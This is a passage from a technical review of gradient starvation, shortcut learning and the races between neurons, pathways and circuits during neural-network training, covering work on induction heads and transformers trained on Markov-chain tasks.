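The advantage shrinks from 43 points to about 9 with group labels and 13 without them. Changing the learning rate and weight decay changed the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training by more than 20 points, so much of the original gap probably reflects a poorly tuned baseline. Spectral decoupling also helped on two other datasets, by about 10 points each when tuned with group labels, but Puli and colleagues ran each method only twice.

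### A rival explanation based on margins

Puli and colleagues don't attribute these gains to removing starvation. They argue that gradient descent favors shortcuts, features that predict the label in training but not reliably elsewhere, because it prefers small weights. On data that a linear model can separate perfectly, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the max-margin solution, which has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1.

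In their example, a shortcut of size 10 agrees with the label 90% of the time, a stable feature of size 1 always agrees, and the remaining inputs are random noise. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut gives a margin of 1 on the 90% of examples where it agrees with the label, while the stable feature needs a weight of 1 to give the same margin. The model can fit the other 10% by memorizing their noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each classified all of them correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. They prove that the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the stable feature when the shortcut is large enough, its exceptions are rare enough, and there are enough noise inputs.

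This example falls outside Theorem 2, which requires different examples to overlap very little. Two examples with the same label and the same shortcut value have an overlap of 101 before noise. Spectral decoupling nevertheless raised test accuracy to 100%. Puli and colleagues explain this by noting that the penalty favors equal margins across examples, which the stable feature can produce but the shortcut can't. Three other losses that discourage large or unequal margins improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA by similar amounts.

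The two explanations overlap, since the equation for spectral decoupling also implies equal margins in a sufficiently flexible network, but they give different reasons why ordinary training fails. Both predict that the penalty will help, so its success can't show that starvation was the cause.

### When starvation helps

Tachet des Combes and colleagues suggested that starvation might partly explain why large networks generalize well. A network that learns mainly frequent features does not learn the peculiarities of individual examples, which would encourage overfitting. This is a form of implicit regularization, a tendency toward simpler solutions that comes from the training process rather than an explicit penalty. Starvation helps when the dominant feature remains reliable on new data. Suppressing such a feature can reduce accuracy, as the drop in average accuracy on CelebA shows.

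*Gradient Starvation* illustrates the opposite case with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in each position. A network that learns to follow the arrows makes no errors on the book, so training no longer pushes it to learn chess. Learning the arrows is harmless in itself, and the only problem is that the network doesn't also learn chess.

The protection against overfitting is also incomplete, because a dominant feature removes the error only on the examples it explains. In Puli and colleagues' example, the model relied on the shortcut but still memorized noise in the examples that the shortcut got wrong.

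### Whether the neglected feature catches up

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) confirm, without assuming a linearized network, that starvation can occur. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, they analyze a two-layer network trained with small batches and the logistic loss. The true label depends on whether two inputs differ (the XOR rule), while a third input is a simpler shortcut. Both features initially grow at a geometric rate, but the shortcut has a head start. As the margin *m* on the majority of examples increases, the growth of the XOR feature falls roughly in proportion to e^−m. At a margin of 4 this factor is 0.018, about the same as in the opening example.

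They prove that, after enough training to learn XOR on its own, the network is almost always right where the shortcut is right and almost always wrong elsewhere. The theorem requires counterexamples to the shortcut to become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. When the researchers simulated networks with a constant share of counterexamples, and that share was large enough, the shortcut's weights grew too large and then shrank, and some neurons learned XOR. In their simplified model of one neuron, if q is the share of counterexamples, the XOR feature grows at the rate

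2q(1 − q) log((1 − q)/q).

This is about 0.40 when q is 10% and 0.09 when q is 1%, so making counterexamples ten times rarer slows learning by a factor of about four but doesn't prevent it.

In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) observed a similar sequence on Colored MNIST, where the network learned color quickly and shape became dominant only later. Adding random noise to the images increased reliance on the shortcut, and smaller batches reduced it. They used the squared-error loss in their theory and still concluded that training on the full dataset at every step favors shortcuts. This counts against a conjecture in *Gradient Starvation* that squared error avoids the problem, although their theory assumes that separate subnetworks exist for the two features.

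A strong shortcut may even help a network learn the true rule. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers to tell whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. A run succeeded if the model correctly classified every example in a test set where the shortcut was always wrong. Among transformers with two layers and two heads per layer, the share of successful runs rose from zero when the shortcut was right in 50% of the training examples to 43% at 70% and 77% at 90%. Among models with one layer and one head, it instead fell from 33% to zero.

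Chou and Hoang propose that once a model has learned a shortcut that fits the majority of examples, the gradients from those examples shrink and the gradients from counterexamples dominate. When the shortcut held in 90% of examples, gradients from counterexamples were 9 to 17 times as large as those from the majority. In the one-layer, one-head models, they were about 9 times as large and pointed in almost exactly the opposite direction. If these figures are averages within each group, the total gradients from the two groups nearly cancel in these models, because the majority is nine times as numerous, so a larger gradient per counterexample is not enough to stop a model from relying on the shortcut.

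Chou and Hoang describe their evidence as correlational, and the 50% condition is an unusual baseline. A shortcut that is right half the time carries no information, so no useful shortcut was competing with the true rule, yet those models still failed to learn it. A partly reliable shortcut might instead help a model learn the rule by giving it an intermediate computation to build on.

Other recent work shows that a preference for simple features need not come from starvation. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyzes two-layer linear networks trained with squared error. Gradient descent from small initial weights learns the strongest patterns in the data first and adds weaker ones later. An idealized version of the Muon optimizer learns them all at the same speed, so the order of learning depends on the optimizer as well as the data. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports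 that, for networks trained on collages of digits and photographs, changing only the activation function altered the course of training. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes an argument that the preference exists before training, because networks with random weights already tend to compute simple functions. If so, a network could favor a shortcut before learning one feature had removed the error needed to learn another.

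### Starved features and separate components

In the theory of gradient starvation, a feature is a direction that can involve every parameter in the network, so two features can compete while using the same neurons, layers and attention heads. Evidence that one feature starved another therefore doesn't show that one component starved another. Concluding that a whole circuit was starved requires further assumptions about how the network computes each feature.

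In some experiments, different parts of the network learn different features. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with a constant share of counterexamples, some neurons specialized in XOR and others in the shortcut. *Complexity Matters* (2024) also reports that networks formed separate subnetworks for the true feature and the shortcut. The networks learned the true feature more slowly when the shortcut was stronger or simpler, and they retained the shortcut even after fully learning the true feature. These findings help explain why retraining only the last layer can reduce reliance on a shortcut. The earlier layers may already compute the true feature, even if the output gives it too little weight.

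Direct measurements are easier when designers assign different inputs to different parts of a network. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) studies networks that combine several kinds of data, each entering through its own layer, called a projector. In one version with a shared loss, images were the less informative kind of data, and the gradient reaching their projector rose at first and then quickly faded. When the researchers added auxiliary losses for each kind of data, both projectors kept receiving substantial gradients.

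The fading gradient fits starvation of a component, but a gradient can also fade because a component has learned all it can. The auxiliary losses don't show which explanation is right, because they give each projector a new task that could sustain its gradient in either case. A stronger test would weaken the dominant input without changing the loss function and check whether the image projector learned more.

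## Theory of races between neurons, pathways and circuits

When parts of a layered network compete, a small early lead can become a large one. The gradient of a weight includes the other weights on its path as factors, so a strong path receives a larger gradient than a weak one, even when both could correct the same error.

### Why a lead grows

Suppose a network adds the outputs of two paths, each a product of two weights, so that they contribute c₁ = u₁v₁ and c₂ = u₂v₂. The target is 1, the loss is ½(c₁ + c₂ − 1)², and e = 1 − c₁ − c₂ is the remaining error. With very small steps, gradient descent changes u₁ at the rate e·v₁ and v₁ at the rate e·u₁. By the product rule,

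dc₁/dt = e(u₁² + v₁²).

If u₁ and v₁ start equal and positive, they stay equal, so u₁² = v₁² = c₁ and the path grows at the rate 2e·c₁, in proportion to its current strength. The second path follows the same rule with the same e, so both grow by the same percentage, and a path that starts twice as strong as the other stays twice as strong. If each path had only one weight, both would grow at the rate e regardless of their strength, and the initial difference would hardly matter.

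For a path of D equal weights, the same calculation gives

dc/dt = D·e·c^(2 − 2/D).

When D is greater than 2, the exponent is greater than 1, so the stronger path also grows by a larger percentage. If the paths start at 0.002 and 0.001, they end as follows:

| Weights in each path | Stronger path | Weaker path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.966 | 0.034 |
| 4 | 0.991 | 0.009 |

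The loss reaches zero in every row. With three weights per path, the value that minimizes the weaker path's conditional loss falls from 0.998 at the start of training to 0.034 at the end, because the stronger path has by then supplied the rest.

Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022), in *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*, extend this to paths made of weight matrices. The pathways race separately to learn each independent input-output pattern in the data. In infinitely wide networks, all pathways start equal and share every pattern. At finite width, random differences in the initial weights make the pathways unequal, and the deeper the pathways are, the more each pattern concentrates in one of them. Their simulations show the same tendency in networks with nonlinear activation functions. They also note that the two parallel pathways of AlexNet, an early image classifier,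 learned different kinds of features, which is consistent with the theory but isn't a test of it.

### Large steps can reverse the result

These results assume very small steps. Kim and Lee (2026) show in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* that larger steps can undo the winner's lead. Their argument depends on sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction. Gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum whose sharpness exceeds 2 divided by the step size. In the example above, the sharpness at zero loss is the sum of D·c^(2 − 2/D) over the paths. Each term in this sum is the same factor that made the stronger path grow faster, so a solution that relies on one strong path is also sharp.

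One of their simulations has two pathways of 20 layers and a target of 1. The sharpness is 20 if one pathway produces the whole output and about 10.7 if each produces half. Step sizes between 0.1 and 0.187 are therefore too large for the first solution but not for the second. At these step sizes, training begins with the usual race. As the leading pathway approaches the target, the output starts to oscillate, and the oscillations move strength to the other pathway until the sharpness falls to the stability limit. Kim and Lee saw the same rebalancing in a small nonlinear network. The effect needs pathways with more than two layers, because with two layers the sharpness is the same however the output is divided.

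The theories of gated pathways and single neurons below also assume very small steps. They are better at describing which pathway or neuron leads early in training than which still leads at the end, at least when training runs close to the stability limit.

### Pathways that see different data

In ordinary networks, different examples activate different neurons. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, model this with gated deep linear networks, which are linear except for gates that switch parts on or off for each example. If W is one weight matrix, then

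−∂L/∂W = Σₚ (weights after W on path p)ᵀ · E(p) · (weights before W on path p)ᵀ,

where the sum covers every path p through W, and E(p) is the remaining error on the examples for which that path is open, combined with their inputs. This generalizes the rate e·v₁ from the two-weight path. Each path has its own effective dataset, and a matrix that lies on many paths receives many terms and learns faster. If each matrix lines up with the main patterns in the data, the equations reduce to one number per matrix and pattern. This is the neural race reduction.

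Saxe and colleagues apply it to routing between, say, ten types of input and ten types of output, which makes a hundred possible tasks. Every task passes through an input layer, a middle layer and an output layer. The middle layer could have a separate section for each task, or tasks could share sections. If P tasks share a section, the input and output layers learn at a speed proportional to √P, and the middle section at a speed proportional to P. For weights of equal size, a section that all hundred tasks share learns 100 times as fast as a dedicated one, and the layers around it learn ten times as fast. When a network contains both kinds, the shared section therefore removes most of the error before the weights in the dedicated ones have grown.

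Which solution wins affects how well the network handles new input-output pairs. In simulations, the shared solution won reliably once training covered about 40% of the pairs, and the network then handled the remaining pairs correctly. The threshold was similar for rotated and scrambled images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. This happened only when the initial weights were small. With large initial weights, networks learned the trained pairs equally well but kept mostly random internal representations and failed on new pairs. The theory takes the gates as given, whereas a real network has to learn them.

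*Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) addresses that gap for networks of rectifiers, which set their own gates. In one task, the classes follow the XOR rule in two inputs, and a third input separates them by a gap of 2Δ, so a straight boundary is enough whenever Δ is above zero. Jarvis and colleagues built one gated network that used the straight boundary and another that used the XOR rule, and calculated how fast each would learn. The ordinary network followed whichever was faster, even when that was the more complicated XOR solution, which it used until Δ reached about 0.82.

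In a second task, the network had to list the properties of objects, and some properties applied in only one of three contexts. It developed one pathway that was always active and three that were each active in two contexts, so none specialized in a single context. Each of these three also produced output for properties that didn't apply, and the other pathways learned to cancel those errors. With two hidden layers, the network matched a gated network only approximately, and the match varied between runs. The method is also informative only when a few pathways can describe the network, which may not be true of large models.

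### Single neurons: alignment, unlocking and racing

*It's not a Lottery, it's a Race* (Pinson, 2026) applies similar reasoning to individual rectifiers in one-hidden-layer networks trained with cross-entropy to tell two classes apart. Training has three overlapping stages.

The first is mutual alignment. A neuron's incoming weights form a vector in input space, and training turns this vector toward a target direction that depends on which examples activate the neuron and on the network's remaining errors on those examples. Neurons whose vectors start in similar directions respond to similar examples, so they turn toward the same target.

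Next comes unlocking. Let a be a neuron's strength, the length of its incoming weight vector times the length of its outgoing one. Under small steps and small initial weights,

da/dt = η·g·cos(θ)·a,

where η is the learning rate, θ is the angle between the neuron and its target, and g measures how much error remains on the neuron's examples. A neuron at right angles to its target turns but doesn't grow. Once it points roughly the right way, it grows exponentially, because a appears on the right-hand side. If one neuron has cos θ = 0.9 and another has 0.6, then by the time the first has grown a thousandfold, the second has grown only a hundredfold.

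In the last stage, neurons with the same target race each other. They also share g, which shrinks as the faster neurons reduce the error, so the slower ones lose their gradient before they can catch up. Pinson uses this to explain the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large random network contains a small subnetwork that could learn the task nearly as well on its own. In this account, the winning neurons are those that began closest to a target direction.

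Pinson tested this on 200 grayscale photographs, with airplanes and cats in one class and cars and birds in the other. The network had 250 hidden neurons and very small initial weights. A neuron's angle to its target after 500 steps, before the loss fell, predicted its final strength well. Merging neurons that had become almost parallel left 150 neurons and raised the loss by only 0.1%. With initial weights of a more usual size, the exponential pattern was weaker, and it was weaker still with 2,000 photographs. Merging neurons damaged the network in both cases.

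Early leads are an imperfect guide to which neurons end up strongest, because some groups of neurons start growing much later than others and the target directions can change once the loss begins to fall. The evidence for racing is mainly the correlation between early alignment and final strength. Well-aligned neurons grow faster anyway, so that correlation could arise even if the leaders did not reduce the gradient reaching the others. Removing the leaders midway through training and checking whether the others grew would distinguish the two explanations.

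### When examples push a neuron the wrong way

Neurons can also respond to some examples in a way that seems to work against the task. In *Towards Understanding The Winner-Take-Most Behavior Of Neural Network Representations*, Peiffer, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2026) trained a network with 1,000 hidden rectifiers on artificial data. Each input contained one of 30 hidden patterns plus random noise, and the network learned to sort the patterns into two classes. Inputs with the same pattern form a cluster.

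Many neurons came to respond more to clusters that already activated them strongly, and less to clusters from the same class that activated them weakly. From about the sixth pass through the data, a neuron's response to the weakly activating clusters moved in the same direction as its response to the opposite class. Yet the error signals for these clusters showed that a stronger response would have reduced their loss.

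This can happen because all examples update the same weights. If z is the neuron's weighted input on one example x, a gradient step with learning rate η changes it by

Δz = −η Σⱼ δⱼ (xⱼ·x),

where the sum covers the examples that activate the neuron, δⱼ is the error signal of example j at the neuron, and xⱼ·x measures how much the two inputs overlap. Suppose the network has nearly learned x, whose error signal is −0.05 and whose overlap with itself is 1. A hard example from the other class has an error signal of +0.6 and an overlap of 0.2 with x. The sum is −0.05 + 0.12 = 0.07, so z falls, even though x alone would have raised it.

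Peiffer and colleagues found that hard examples, whose noise made them resemble the other class, began to dominate the loss around the time the losing clusters changed direction. Rectifiers increase the hard examples' relative influence on a neuron's gradient, because a losing cluster that rarely activates the neuron contributes little to that gradient. Other neurons must then classify the losing clusters correctly, so different neurons end up classifying different clusters.

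The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the rectifiers, used a single hidden neuron or reduced the noise, and accuracy in those cases was only about 80%. The noise result supports their explanation, though less noise also changes the task in other ways. The global gradient reduced one neuron's response to a cluster because the hard examples benefited more from the change. The experiments used simple artificial data, so they don't show how common this is in large networks.

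### Two circuits in a small transformer

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed theory of competition between circuits. In its task, a transformer reads several pairs of tokens, followed by the first token of one pair, and has to predict the second. After "a b, g h, g", the answer is "h". Common tokens have a usual partner that the model can memorize (in-weights learning). Rare tokens appear too seldom for that, so the model has to find the answer in the prompt (in-context learning). It can do this with an induction head, a circuit that finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it.

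The simplest model has two layers with one attention head each and about 50,000 parameters. Musat and colleagues prove that its average gradient can stay within a 28-dimensional space. This space is an invariant manifold, meaning that if the parameters start in it, training never moves them out.

The proof relies on symmetry. If every common pair plays the same role, swapping one pair for another leaves the task unchanged, so the average gradient cannot favor particular tokens. The only two operations on tokens that treat all pairs alike are matching a token with itself and matching it with its usual partner. Similar reasoning about positions leaves two more, attending to the same position and to the previous one. These four operations give the first layer four dimensions. The second layer can apply each of them to original tokens or to information from the first head, on each side of the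 comparison, which gives 16 dimensions. The output layer supplies the other eight. The theorem doesn't prove that parameters starting elsewhere will approach this space, although they did in the experiments.

Only four of the 28 directions grew much during training. Three form the induction head:

- α makes the first head attend to the previous token.
- β makes the second head look for a position where the first head found the current token.
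- γ makes the output layer read the token that the second head retrieved.

The fourth direction, whose strength is m here, links a token directly to its usual partner. Keeping only α, β and γ in the trained model preserved 75% accuracy on in-context questions, compared with 77% for the whole model. Dropping any one of the three reduced accuracy to 5% or less. Keeping only the fourth direction gave 99% accuracy on questions about memorized pairs. Training with only these four directions closely matched ordinary training, so they account for most of what the model learned.

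### How much gradient the memory circuit removes

Memory usually develops first. Theorem 2 gives its effect on the induction head. Let f_r be the share of questions about rare tokens, and let f_v be the chance that a common token's partner in the prompt differs from its usual one. Once the memory circuit is fully formed, the induction head's average gradient is approximately

(f_r + (1 − f_r)·f_v) × its gradient without the memory circuit.

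The formula adds up contributions from three kinds of question. On rare tokens, the memory circuit gives no answer, so the induction head receives its full gradient. On common tokens with their usual partner, memory already gives the right answer, so the induction head receives almost no gradient. On common tokens with an unusual partner, memory gives a wrong answer, but this hardly changes the gradient, because with a large vocabulary and a weak induction head, the right answer would have a probability close to zero even without memory.

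If f_r is 0.1 and f_v is 0.2, the factor is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, so the induction head receives 28% of its original gradient. If f_r is 0.02 and f_v is 0, it receives 2%. Even a few exceptions make a large difference, since raising f_v to 0.1 while f_r stays at 0.02 brings the factor to about 0.12.

This is gradient starvation between two identifiable circuits instead of two features. A smaller gradient delays the induction head, but the head can still form. Under plain gradient descent, a gradient that is always 50 times smaller would take about 50 times as long to make the same progress. Adam's rescaling would cancel part of the delay.

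Starvation only partly explains why the induction head develops late. In the main two-layer experiment, 90% of tokens were rare, so the theorem allows a cut of at most about 10%, yet memory developed well before the induction head. A likely reason is that α, β and γ depend on one another, like the weights on a path, whereas the memory circuit has only one part.

### Repetition and the choice between induction heads

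Natural text is bursty, meaning that a word that appears once in a document is likely to appear again. Theorem 3 covers prompts in which the relevant pair appears b times. Each copy pushes the induction head in the same direction, while the irrelevant pairs cancel out on average, so the head's gradient is about b times as large as with one copy. If the memory circuit has cut the gradient to 2% of its original single-copy value, five copies bring it back to about 10%. The result holds when the prompt contains many more pairs than copies. The experiments used only four pairs per prompt, so the theorem is at best a rough guide at that size.

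A transformer with three layers can build an induction head from layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. To see which pair a model would use, Musat and colleagues trained several thousand models on rare tokens only, so that the models couldn't rely on memory. They varied the initial strength of two matching steps, the one between layers 1 and 2 and the one between layers 2 and 3, and started everything else at zero.

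A head start didn't always decide which circuit won. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 tended to win when its own matching step started strong. But the circuit in layers 1 and 3 benefited from a strong matching step between layers 1 and 2, which it doesn't use. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need both steps to start strong. Musat and colleagues suggest that a strong step between layers 2 and 3 helps this circuit indirectly, by promoting the circuit in layers 2 and 3, which then holds back the one in layers 1 and 3.

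The circuit in layers 2 and 3 had a sharp boundary with each of the other two, so a tiny change in the initial weights could change which circuit won. The boundary between the other two was gradual, perhaps because both begin with the same head in layer 1 and can cooperate. This explanation is tentative, but the pattern shows that a circuit's chance of winning can depend on the other circuits that compete with its rivals.

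### What the assumptions exclude

The proofs cover attention-only transformers, which lack the feed-forward layers that could also store memorized associations. Musat and colleagues argue that the invariant space extends to models with those layers, but that alone doesn't establish how much the gradient is reduced in those models.

They also assume orthonormal embeddings, so the vectors for different tokens are perpendicular and have length one. In a real language model, related words have related vectors, so learning one association also affects others. The heads' value maps, which determine what information each head copies and where it writes that information, are fixed. Two circuits therefore cannot compete by changing what a head writes, and the paper only sketches how to relax this condition.

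Theorem 2 also requires the rival memory circuit to be saturated, meaning that it answers its questions almost perfectly. The theorem's error term includes the vocabulary size times e^−m. With the 80 tokens in the two-layer experiment, this is about 4 when m is 3 and 0.004 when m is 10, so the formula is of little use while memory is still forming. Many associations in natural text never reach saturation, because a word can have several plausible successors and memory can only learn their probabilities.

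Another condition is that the token's usual partner doesn't appear elsewhere in the prompt. With random prompts of four pairs and 16 common tokens, violations of this condition add an error of roughly 0.25 when only 2% of tokens are rare. That is more than ten times the predicted factor of 0.02, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a fiftyfold cut in a model that small. A larger vocabulary of common tokens would reduce this error, but the 28-dimensional description also requires those tokens to be interchangeable, and a larger vocabulary would not make them so.

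## Controlled experiments on competing circuits in small transformers

The theory of races between circuits predicts that a small early lead can decide which circuit a network ends up using. To test this, researchers need a task with several known solutions and a network small enough that they can find the circuit behind each one. They can then slow down or speed up one circuit and see what happens to the others.

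Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, built a task from Markov chains. A Markov chain moves at random between a fixed set of states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A chain with ten states is defined by a table of 100 transition probabilities. The researchers generated a set of random chains before training. Each training sequence came from one of these chains, and a two-layer transformer learned to predict every next state without being told which chain had produced the sequence.

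### Four ways to predict the next state

The transformer can solve this task in at least four ways:

| | From single states | From pairs of neighboring states |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizing | Predict each state as often as it has appeared in the sequence | Predict what has usually followed the current state in the sequence |
| Memorizing | Use the frequency of each state to identify the training chain, then apply that chain's stored probabilities | Do the same, but use the frequency of each pair to identify the chain |

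The generalizing strategies are forms of in-context learning. Suppose the current state has occurred 40 times before and state 7 followed it 19 times. Generalizing from pairs then gives state 7 a probability of (19 + 1)/(40 + 10) = 40%, where the added numbers correct for small counts. This works equally well on new chains. Memorizing from pairs does badly on them, but it is more accurate on the training chains because the network needs only enough of the sequence to recognize the chain.

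Park and colleagues varied the number of chains from 4 to 2,048 and modeled the transformer's output as a weighted average of the four strategies, with an almost perfect fit. With 64 chains, the strategy with the largest weight was first single-state generalizing, then pair generalizing, and, after a gradual shift that began at about 1,000 steps, pair memorizing. The researchers fitted the weights only on sequences from training chains, but the weights also predicted how performance on new chains first improved and then declined.

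A network four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before pair generalizing appeared. Park and colleagues suggest that wider networks memorize faster, which gives the generalizing strategy less chance to develop. But in these experiments they didn't speed up or slow down either strategy on its own. The fit also forces the weights to sum to one, so one strategy's weight can rise only if another's falls, whether or not the circuits interfere with each other.

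### A threshold near 94 chains

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) used the same task and located the circuits by replacing the signal along one connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the predictions changed. They found that pair generalizing uses an induction head. In pair memorizing, the first layer encodes each pair of neighboring states, the second attention layer averages these codes over the sequence, and the last feed-forward layer uses the average to retrieve a chain's probabilities. When the researchers replaced this average with one from another chain's sequence, the network predicted according to the other chain.

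Every network began with single-state generalizing. With fewer than about 94 training chains, it then moved to single-state memorizing and gradually to pair memorizing. With more than 94, it abruptly developed an induction head instead. With exactly 94, the result depended on the random initial weights. Of 64 such networks, some formed an induction head early and the rest had not formed one after 50,000 steps.

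Gibson and colleagues propose a difference in speed as the explanation. Memorizing takes longer when there are more chains to store, while the induction head takes about the same time regardless of the number of chains. The two times cross near 94 chains. Speed alone doesn't explain why the slower circuit fails to appear later, so the explanation must also include a way for the faster circuit to suppress the slower one.

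### The gate argument

Let circuit A be the induction head and circuit B the memorizing circuit, and let P_A and P_B be the probabilities that they give to the correct next state. Suppose the network mixes them with a gate g between 0 and 1:

P = g·P_A + (1 − g)·P_B.

The loss is −log P. Gradient descent changes the gate in proportion to

−∂L/∂g = (P_A − P_B)/P,

so the gate moves toward whichever circuit currently predicts better. If the circuits have separate parameters w_A and w_B, the chain rule gives

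−∂L/∂w_A = (g/P)·∂P_A/∂w_A

−∂L/∂w_B = ((1 − g)/P)·∂P_B/∂w_B.

Each circuit's gradient is therefore proportional to its share of the output. Suppose P_A = 0.2, P_B = 0.4 and g = 0.5. Then P = 0.3, and both circuits' gradients are multiplied by 0.5/0.3 = 1.67. Because B predicts better, training lowers g. When g reaches 0.1, P is 0.38, and the multiplier is 0.26 for A and 2.37 for B. A now learns about six times more slowly than before for the same ∂P_A/∂w_A, although neither circuit has changed. If the gate adjusts faster than the circuits do, a small early difference can determine which circuit dominates, even when A would eventually have predicted better.

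The transformer has no single parameter that acts as this gate. Its circuits add their contributions to the logits rather than to the probabilities, so they receive the same error signal at the output, and a strong circuit weakens the other by shrinking that error. The suppression theorem of Musat and colleagues describes this second mechanism. With either mechanism, the faster circuit should hold back the slower one, and the experiments below don't distinguish between them.

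### Slowing one circuit and speeding up the other

To slow the induction head, Gibson and colleagues targeted its first step, attention to the previous state. They split this attention weight, A′, into two parts:

A = 0.1·A′ + 0.9·stop(A′),

where "stop" marks a stopped gradient. The two parts add up to A′, so the network computes exactly what it did before, but the gradient through this attention weight is a tenth of its usual size. The threshold roughly doubled. Networks with between about 94 and 190 training chains, which would ordinarily have formed an induction head, now memorized instead.

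This is strong evidence that the training signal reaching one part of the network helped determine which circuit developed. The change did not affect the architecture, the data or the range of functions the network could compute. The researchers also trained for ten times as many steps, so an induction head that was only delayed would have had time to form. The competing circuit at this threshold is single-state memorizing, which doesn't need the first-layer attention that induction heads and pair memorizing both use. A separate check found that its development was unaffected. The size of the shift is harder to interpret, because the optimizer the researchers normally use, AdamW (Adam with weight decay), can partly cancel a reduction in the gradient.

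In a second test, they sped up memorizing by adding a learned vector for the correct chain to the input of the last feed-forward layer. The threshold rose about tenfold. The added vector also made memorizing easier, because the network no longer had to identify the chain itself. The result is consistent with the first test but is weaker evidence about gradients.

Between about 94 and 7,000 chains, the induction head formed first and then gave way to pair memorizing, which has a lower loss on the training chains. Above 7,000, the network appears to lack the capacity to memorize well enough for memorizing to help. The upper figure is extrapolated from how the changeover slowed as chains were added, and a different extrapolation gave about 5,000. The lower threshold thus depends on which circuit develops faster, and the upper one on how much the network can store. Neither number applies to natural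 text, which doesn't come from a fixed set of equally common and unrelated sources.

### Where the induction head's first gradient comes from

The parts of an induction head depend on one another, so it is not obvious how any of them starts to grow. Let u be the strength of the first layer's attention to the previous state, and v the strength of the second layer's search for earlier occurrences of the current state. Both start near zero. If the loss depended only on the product uv, the point u = v = 0 would be a saddle point like the one in the two-weight chain, and nothing would favor positive values over negative ones.

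Gibson and colleagues studied this in a simplified attention-only transformer and found that each part also receives a weak gradient of its own. For u, it is approximately

du/dt ≈ F/(3N),

where N is the length of the sequence and F measures how much likelier than chance a sequence is to return to a state after two steps. With ten states, F is about 0.08. The gradient exists because the first layer also affects the output directly. If the next state is slightly likely to repeat the previous one, attending to the previous state slightly improves the prediction. The finished induction head doesn't use this direct route. The first layer thus begins to learn its role in the circuit because of a small statistical advantage that has nothing to do with that role.

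To check this, the researchers redrew the second-to-last state of each sequence at random, which removed the tendency to return. With the original data, both u and v grew in proportion to training time t. With the altered data, v still grew in proportion to t, but u grew in proportion to t², as expected if its gradient now came only through v. The theory also predicts how the time needed to form an induction head depends on sequence length. That prediction held in some less restricted transformers but failed with rotary position encoding, a common way of representing word order in language models.

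### In-context learning that appears and then fades

Competition explains why one strategy replaces another, but not why a network first learns the strategy it later abandons. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that the later strategy can help the earlier one develop.

The task uses images of handwritten characters from 12,800 classes, each with its own label. A prompt contains two characters with their labels, followed by a third character, the query, whose label the network must give. One of the first two characters always belongs to the query's class, so the network can copy the label from the prompt. Each class keeps its label throughout training, so the network can instead store the association in its parameters. The main model was an attention-only transformer with two layers of eight heads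 each.

Four tests, with prompts unlike those in training, separate the strategies:

| Test | Prompt | Strategy that succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| In-context | The labels are 0 and 1, which have no stored association with the characters | In-context learning |
| In-weights | Neither the query's class nor its label appears in the prompt | Pure in-weights learning |
| Hybrid | The query's label appears, but next to a character from another class | Hybrid or pure in-weights learning |
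| Flip | The two labels have traded places | In-context learning gives the label in the prompt, and the hybrid gives the one from training |

The hybrid strategy, which the paper calls context-constrained in-weights learning, uses stored associations to choose among the labels that appear in the prompt. It fails if the right label isn't there. In-context learning dominated at first, and both it and the hybrid were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences. The hybrid then became dominant and in-context learning disappeared. Pure in-weights learning barely rose above chance.

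To find out which part of the network had changed, Singh and colleagues combined weights from different checkpoints of the same training run. They first put the final second layer and output weights into earlier checkpoints. This barely changed the behavior of checkpoints taken after the initial period, in which the network had learned little. They then combined the first layer and input embeddings from one checkpoint with second layers from later ones. The network still behaved as it had at the earlier checkpoint.

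The second layer therefore worked in much the same way under both strategies, while the first layer changed its role. During in-context learning, first-layer heads at each label attended to the character before it, so the second layer could find the label whose character matched the query. Later, these heads attended to the label itself. The researchers believe the first layer had learned to turn each label into a representation of a typical character from its class, which the second layer could match to the query as before. They could not verify that step directly.

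### How a rival can help

If the strategies share a layer, training on one could prepare that layer for the other. Singh and colleagues tested this by assigning labels to classes at random in every prompt, so that only in-context learning could work. A new network trained on this data stayed on a plateau for a long time, whereas in-context learning had emerged quickly with the original data, where another solution was available. In-context learning also developed quickly on the new data when the researchers supplied a fixed second layer from a network that had ended with the hybrid strategy.

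That second layer had already been through a phase of in-context learning, which might have left something useful behind. They therefore trained another network on data that only the hybrid could solve and took its second layer at different points in training. Layers taken after about 10 million to 32 million sequences still enabled in-context learning. Earlier ones had not learned enough, and later ones were probably too specialized.

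The help seems to have gone mainly from the hybrid to in-context learning. When the researchers prevented first-layer heads from attending to the previous token throughout training, in-context learning never appeared, but the hybrid developed at nearly its usual pace. The hybrid therefore didn't need in-context learning, and the early dominance of in-context learning had not slowed it much. But after a network had fully learned the hybrid on its own, switching to the original data no longer produced in-context learning.

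A simplified model combines cooperation with competition. Let E₁ be the error of the in-context strategy and E₂ the error of the hybrid. The loss is

L = (E₁ + μ)·E₂ + αC,

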